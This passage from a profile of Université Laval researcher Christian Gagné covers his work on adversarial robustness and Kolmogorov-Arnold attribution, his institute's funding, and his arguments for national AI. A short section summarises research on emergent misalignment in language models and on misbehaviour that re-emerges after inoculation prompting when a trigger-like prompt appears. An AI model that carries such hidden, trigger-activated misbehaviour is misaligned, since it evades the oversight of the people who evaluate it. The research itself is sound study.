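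Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, is to let the model learn the task first and raise the strength of the alterations gradually. If the target is ε_goal, the strength at epoch t is:

- 0 while t < 12
- ε_goal × (t − 12)/25 while 12 ≤ t < 37
- ε_goal from t = 37 to the end

For a target of 4/255, the strength at epoch 22 is 1.6/255. When the team switched directly from zero to full strength instead of raising it gradually, accuracy collapsed and recovered only if the switch came early.

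With the schedule, Swin classified 73.8% of unaltered aircraft photographs correctly, and its accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 32.0%. The team tried six pretrained models on five datasets. Accuracy on unaltered images improved in all thirty pairings, but at 4/255, accuracy under attack fell in nine. In one of these, a model that identified dog breeds dropped from 31.6% to 26.3%. At 8/255, the standard procedure did so badly that the schedule gave higher accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images in almost every pairing.

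To combine the two kinds of accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all strengths from zero to the target:

(1/ε_goal) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_goal

For Swin on aircraft, the average rises from 6.1% to 53.8%, and it improves in all thirty pairings at both strengths. The average makes sense if some inputs are altered a lot, some a little and some not at all. It is a generous measure of security, because an attacker who can use the full strength has little reason to use less.

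Robust pretraining still helps. A robustly pretrained Swin, fine-tuned in the standard way on the aircraft task, scored 74.0% on unaltered images and 56.5% under attack. With the schedule, an ordinary model is nearly as accurate on unaltered images but far less accurate under attack. The tests cover only image classification, so it is unknown whether the same approach would work for language models.

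### From network parts to formulas

Gagné's Discovery grant for 2025–2030, worth $235,000, is titled "Neuro-symbolic Approaches for Robust and Interpretable Machine Learning". Neuro-symbolic methods combine neural networks with formulas, rules, programs or other representations that people can read and check. Gagné says on his home page that he works on them to improve interpretability.

*High-order Component Attribution via Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Samy Mammeri and Gagné, extends COAR, a method that Shah, Ilyas and Mądry presented in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). Mammeri, an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science, became a research assistant in Gagné's group in May 2025. COAR estimates how much each component of a network, such as a single image filter, contributes to a given prediction. It fits a linear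 model, which assigns each component a fixed effect and adds the effects up.

Adding up the effects of individual components fails when the components depend on each other. Suppose two filters both detect whiskers and either is enough. The score for "cat" is 5 with one or both filters on and 1 with neither. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when the corresponding filter is on and 0 when it is off. The best linear model of the four cases is 2 + 2z₁ + 2z₂, which gives 6 with both filters, 4 with either one and 2 with neither, so it is off by one in every case. The formula 1 + 4z₁ + 4z₂ − 4z₁z₂ gets all four right. Its last term is the interaction, and the mixed partial derivative ∂²/∂z₁∂z₂ gives that term's coefficient, −4, which is negative because the filters are redundant.

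Mammeri and Gagné replace the linear model with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which applies a learned curve to each input instead of multiplying it by a weight. In the notation of *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025), unit j of the next layer is the sum Σᵢ φⱼ,ᵢ(xᵢ), where each φ is a function of a single variable. Two layers of such sums can express an interaction such as the product z₁z₂, which equals ½[(z₁ + z₂)² − z₁² − z₂²] and so needs only addition, fixed multipliers and squares.

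The method switches off or alters components, records how the prediction changes, and fits the Kolmogorov-Arnold network to the results. It then approximates the learned curves with ordinary formulas and differentiates these to find the interactions. In preliminary results reported in the abstract on Mila's website, the approach predicted the effect of such changes more accurately than linear methods on standard image classifiers. According to the abstract, the formulas could later help with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour.

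Gagné's second grant in this area is $80,000 for "Generative Models for Symbolic Models", for 2024–2026. It comes from IVADO, a Quebec AI research consortium, under a research group called "IA sûre et alignée" (safe and aligned AI). His CV gives only the title and the amount, but a symbolic model is presumably a formula or program, and the generative model a neural network that produces one. Gagné had already studied a similar approach in a 2023 article with David Wittenberg and Franz Rothlauf of the University of Mainz. It examined a form of genetic programming in which a neural network learns from the better programs and generates new ones, in place of crossover and mutation.

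Mammeri's later work also fits the title of the IVADO grant, though this does not establish that the grant paid for it. Mila's page for him includes the abstract of *SNIP++* (2026), a paper on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that reproduces given data. From the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 5), for example, a symbolic regression program might produce x² + 1. Earlier neural networks had learned to match whole formulas with whole curves, but could not predict how editing part of a formula would change its curve. *SNIP++* trains a network to match the parts as well.

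### Robustness and alignment

The name of IVADO's research group covers two different properties. Robustness, the subject of Ngnawé's papers, concerns whether a model stays correct when its input changes. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the goals that people intended. An aircraft classifier can have exactly the right goal and still misread a photograph with a few altered pixels. The 20-metre lens of Gagné's early career illustrates the opposite case. Nobody had tampered with the input, and the search did well by its fitness function, but the function left out something that a lens designer would want. (The "alignment" in the title of the 2019 paper is unrelated and refers to matching pictures by their features.)

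Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. This occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task leads to misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Because the prompts are ordinary and the fault lies in what the model learned, a test for altered inputs could miss it.

Gagné's papers up to 2025 address robustness and interpretability, and none of those listed in his CV has emergent misalignment in its title. Mammeri has worked on it directly. One of the abstracts on his Mila page matches *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which examines a remedy in which the model is asked for the bad behaviour during training. The model is supposed to associate the behaviour with that request and behave well without it. But the behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the request,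 and the paper finds that similarity in the model's internal activations predicts this better than similarity in wording. Like the work on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, this research involves looking inside a model for causes that its answers alone don't reveal.

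## Directing the IID and speaking on AI policy, 2019–2026

Gagné became director of the IID in 2019, after a year as deputy director of Laval's Big Data Research Centre. He also received his CIFAR chair in 2019. The university and Quebec's economy ministry announced the institute's creation on 29 January 2020, according to AI Québec's *Institute Intelligence and Data*.

The IID connects researchers who already have posts elsewhere in the university. Its four founding centres work on big data, geospatial intelligence, logistics, and robotics and machine intelligence. Leduc (2023), in *L'irrésistible ascension*, a supplement to the Quebec City newspaper *Le Soleil*, counted 70 researchers. The Institut intelligence et données' *Rapport biennal 2023-2025* (2026) puts the number at more than 100, from eleven faculties and some other universities. They work in four areas: the physical environment;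 health and the life sciences; methods of AI and data processing; and ethics, privacy and social acceptability. Gagné's research on robust networks falls under methods, and his microscopy work falls under health.

Gagné manages the institute with Lynda Robitaille, who handles administration and partnerships, and Jean-François Lalonde, the deputy scientific director and his co-author on learning from few images. The deans of five faculties keep the institute's priorities in line with the university's, and a scientific committee advises on research and on transferring results to industry. About ten research professionals supervise the projects. Gagné therefore doesn't decide the institute's direction alone, but he speaks for it when governments fund it, and most of his public statements identify him as its director.

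Students do much of the institute's work with companies. In Laval's professional master's degree in AI, each student spends eight months at a company, supervised by an IID data scientist, and 212 had done so by the time of the report. One of them, Jean-Philippe Mazet, worked for the power company Hydro-Québec in 2024. High-voltage cables heat up and sag as they carry more power. Mazet's method filtered a cable's vibrations, compared them with a bank of mechanical simulations to estimate the tension, and calculated the sag from that. Its average error on a real line was about 21 cm, which the IID considers comparable to the best commercial systems.

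The IID also managed DEEL, the aerospace project that helped fund the research on fragile decisions. DEEL ended in December 2025 after producing 67 publications and 24 doctorates. The institute puts the total investment at $6.7 million, somewhat more than the figure in Gagné's CV. A separate $3.4 million research programme with the insurer Intact focuses on AI and large datasets in insurance. Intact has renewed it for four years with another $1 million.

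### Public money

By its own count, the IID has brought in $22 million for research and innovation since 2020. For 2023–2025, it reported spending of $8.01 million and revenue of $8.26 million, 77% of it from government grants and 21% from private sources. Because most of its revenue comes from government grants, a change in provincial policy would affect the institute quickly.

Gagné was on sabbatical from January to August 2023. Denis Laurendeau, a departmental colleague who had sat on Gagné's thesis committee, was interim director when Quebec awarded the university up to $3 million to support the institute and a regional centre of AI expertise until 2025. Gouvernement du Québec's *Maintenir la compétitivité du Québec en intelligence artificielle* (2023) dates the announcement to 29 June and quotes Laurendeau on wanting to develop AI from real-world data with the support of basic research.

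Gagné was directing the institute again when it received its next provincial grant. On 10 April 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced the grant of $2 million over two years to cover the institute's running costs and set up a centre of expertise in generative AI. The centre will evaluate AI models and specialise them for Quebec's language and culture. The institute's website had a section for the centre by late November, when the Institut intelligence et données published *Retour Journées scientifiques de l'IID 2026* (2026), an account of its two-day meeting. Nearly 200 people attended the lectures, and two of Gagné's doctoral students, Meryam Chaieb and Catherine Bouchard, won the top two prizes for research posters.

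A third agreement involves the institute in government work. On 21 August 2026 Université Laval (2026) and Quebec's ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology announced a secure test bench where civil servants and academics will try out uses of AI in public services. The province will pay $2.1 million over two years and may add $1 million for a third. The IID will help supervise the experiments and share the lessons from them. Gagné, quoted as director, stressed finding AI's limits as well as its uses, and hoped for AI that was more "sovereign" both technically and culturally. He remains director, according to Université Laval's *Institute Intelligence and Data (IID)*.

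The institute has a smaller role in tamIA, a computing cluster for academic AI research that opened on the Laval campus in April 2025. The IID helps the university's research office promote the cluster to Laval's researchers. Université Laval (2025) put the investment at $21.6 million, including $13 million from the federal government and $6.4 million from Quebec.

### Consultations, articles and a letter

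Gagné's name appears on several documents about AI policy, but he wrote only some of them. In 2023 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the province on innovation, ran a public reflection on how to regulate AI. The council's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* lists him among 24 people whom its working group on governance consulted in workshops, discussion groups or interviews.

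Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of Quebec's order of engineers, wrote the group's report. They recommended a framework law that would ban uses of AI with unacceptable risks, set conditions for those with significant risks and leave harmless ones largely alone. The law would regulate uses rather than the technology, with a possible exception for generative AI and very capable systems. An independent body would inspect, hear complaints and impose penalties. Hulin and Larivière-Mantha present their recommendations as a synthesis of the group's positions, so it is unclear which ones Gagné supported. One of their principles is that Quebec should seek a form of digital sovereignty and make sure that AI models suit its circumstances. This resembles Gagné's later argument, though it is unclear whether he suggested the idea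 to the group or encountered it there.

(Ottawa was then considering its own AI legislation, in Bill C-27. The Gagné who testified to Parliament about that bill was Jean-François Gagné, a different person.)

His own opinions are clearer in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Laval republished it on 18 March 2024. In *Gemini de Google intègre les dernières avancées technologiques*, Gagné (2024) explained why Google had trained its new model, Gemini, on text, sound, images and video together. A model learns more about birds, for instance, from descriptions, songs and pictures than from any one of them. He considered such models a step toward general AI, then discussed the risks.

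Gagné wrote that some researchers fear catastrophe if malicious groups obtain a powerful general AI, and want development to slow down. Others think general AI is very far off, because current models imitate their training data and lack a detailed understanding of the world. Still others object that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as bias, misleading content, environmental damage and the dominance of the largest technology companies. Gagné placed himself somewhere between these camps. He thought usable general AI was still distant and would need further breakthroughs, notably in symbolic modelling and reasoning. He did not consider superhuman AI a short-term threat, but he saw it as a cause for concern and thought society should prepare to manage it responsibly.

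This article may be his only published statement on catastrophic risk. He takes no position on a slowdown and doesn't discuss alignment. His estimate of how far models are from general AI applies to those of early 2024, and models have since become much better at reasoning. The article fits his later work on neuro-symbolic methods.

In February 2025 Gagné commented on a survey of Quebec internet users as its guest expert. Among people who knew or used generative AI, 89% had at least one fear about it, most often the spread of false news. According to the Académie de la transformation numérique's *Une majorité d'internautes a de la difficulté à reconnaître l'intervention de l'intelligence* (2025), Gagné called the perceived risks legitimate but said they could be avoided, depending on how people develop and introduce the technology. He also thought it healthy to stay somewhat sceptical of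 what the tools produce.

That spring, during Canada's federal election campaign, he co-signed an open letter in *La Presse*. Law professors Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa wrote it to demand rules on the use of AI in elections. They cited cyberattacks on Romania's electoral institutions, realistic fakes aimed at female politicians in Brazil, and an attempt to discourage voting in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. The other co-signatories were Quebec's chief scientist and the heads of three AI organisations, according to IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2025).

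By signing the letter, Gagné endorsed its main demand. His signature is weaker evidence of his views on the details, which come from a policy statement published two months earlier. That statement proposed clear legal rules, codes of conduct for parties, independent teams to monitor elections, and international arrangements for responding to interference.

### The case for national AI

Gagné has argued at greatest length for what he calls national AI, meaning models that a country develops and controls itself and that suit its language and culture. He made the case in a November 2025 talk at Rendez-vous IA Québec, a conference that the IID organised with the economic development agency Québec International. Université Laval published an interview about it beforehand.

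Gagné begins with Canada's and Quebec's dependence on a few American companies, which he says have lined up behind President Trump. He says Canadians would suffer if Washington restricted access to these companies' models or raised the price, and he speaks of economic blackmail. The federal government has since adopted a similar aim. Building the foundations of sovereign AI is one of the six pillars of its *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada*, launched on 4 June 2026. The bank RBC sees another pillar, helping Canadian AI companies grow, as a further answer to dependence. But a domestic model would remove only one kind of dependence, because the processors that train and run it would probably still be designed in the United States.

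Gagné next says that American law reaches data in Canada, but the published version needs correcting. It dates the CLOUD Act to the mid-2000s and describes it as giving US intelligence and government services a right to data that American cloud companies store, even on Canadian servers. Congress passed the act in 2018, while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. It requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the server is.

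To read the contents of an account, investigators still generally need a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena or court order is enough for some other records. The act does not give anyone a standing right to browse a health database. It also does not require companies to be able to decrypt what they store, so a hospital that keeps its own encryption keys has some protection, at least until a cloud service has to decrypt the files to work on them. Separately, when Gagné spoke, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person.

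He is therefore right that storing data in Canada doesn't put them beyond American law, though the law gives narrower access than the article implies. It is less clear that a national model would solve the problem, because the law applies to whoever controls the data, regardless of who trained the model. A Quebec ministry could keep its files out of an American provider's hands by running a Chinese or American model on its own machines, while running a Quebec-made model on an American company's cloud would expose them to American law.

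Gagné says that he and many colleagues felt powerless against the largest companies until 2025, when DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France convinced him that a country could build competitive models with far fewer resources. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about US$5.6 million. This is very little by the standards of the leading American laboratories, but it covers only processor time for the final training run, at rental prices, and excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the machines. Even that partial figure is close to the IID's entire revenue for 2023–2025. Mistral is a poor example of building models with few resources, since it raised €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025 alone.

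Gagné considers open models, whose code or trained weights anyone can download, a cheaper option. An institute can fine-tune one on local material without paying for the original training. He objects to using them unmodified because they are often poorly suited to Quebec's language and culture, particularly its expressions. For example, "c'est de valeur" looks as if it means that something is valuable, but in Quebec it means "that's a pity".

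He offers no measurements to support this, and they are needed because a large foreign model may have been trained on more Quebec French than a small local one ever will be. A fair test would compare several models' scores on the same regional expressions with their scores on standard French, then measure how much fine-tuning reduces the difference. The planned generative AI centre would be well suited to run this test, since its mission is to evaluate and specialise models.

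Gagné cites Apertus as proof that a small country can go further. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the model with their national supercomputing centre in September 2025, and Gagné describes it as multilingual, sovereign and trained entirely in Switzerland. The Swiss team published the weights, the code and the means of reconstructing the training data, so outsiders can examine it far more closely than most open models. Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can build a large language model, but doing so takes a lot of computing power. The team trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on as many as 4,096 Nvidia processors. At full capacity, tamIA will have 75 servers. Even with eight such processors in each, it would have only 600, shared by researchers across Canada.

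One objection to a national model is that it would cost a great deal and still be worse than what people already use. Gagné concedes that Apertus is not the best-performing model, but says that it is version 1.0 and that the concept works. This answers the doubt about feasibility, but it doesn't explain why a civil servant or a student would choose the weaker tool, or who would pay to keep improving it as the leading models advance. In the February 2025 survey, 70% of Quebecers who used generative AI or planned to were unwilling to pay for it, so the money would have to come mainly from governments and institutions.

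By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. This strengthens Gagné's case for adapting open models and weakens the case for training one from scratch. A foreign company can't withdraw weights that Quebec has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. Its choices about what the model should say also remain in the weights until someone finds and changes them. Apertus still has an advantage for users who need to know what data a model was trained on, which matters more in a courtroom or a hospital than in casual conversation.

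Gagné also has an institutional interest in the argument. Five months after the talk, his institute received the grant for its generative AI centre, which he called a key to sovereign AI rooted in Quebec's French language and culture. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and he had already made the case in public before the grant. The funding suggests limits on what he can attempt. The April grant has to cover the institute's ordinary operations as well as the new centre, the August grant is for testing AI in public services, and neither announcement includes a budget for training a large model from scratch.
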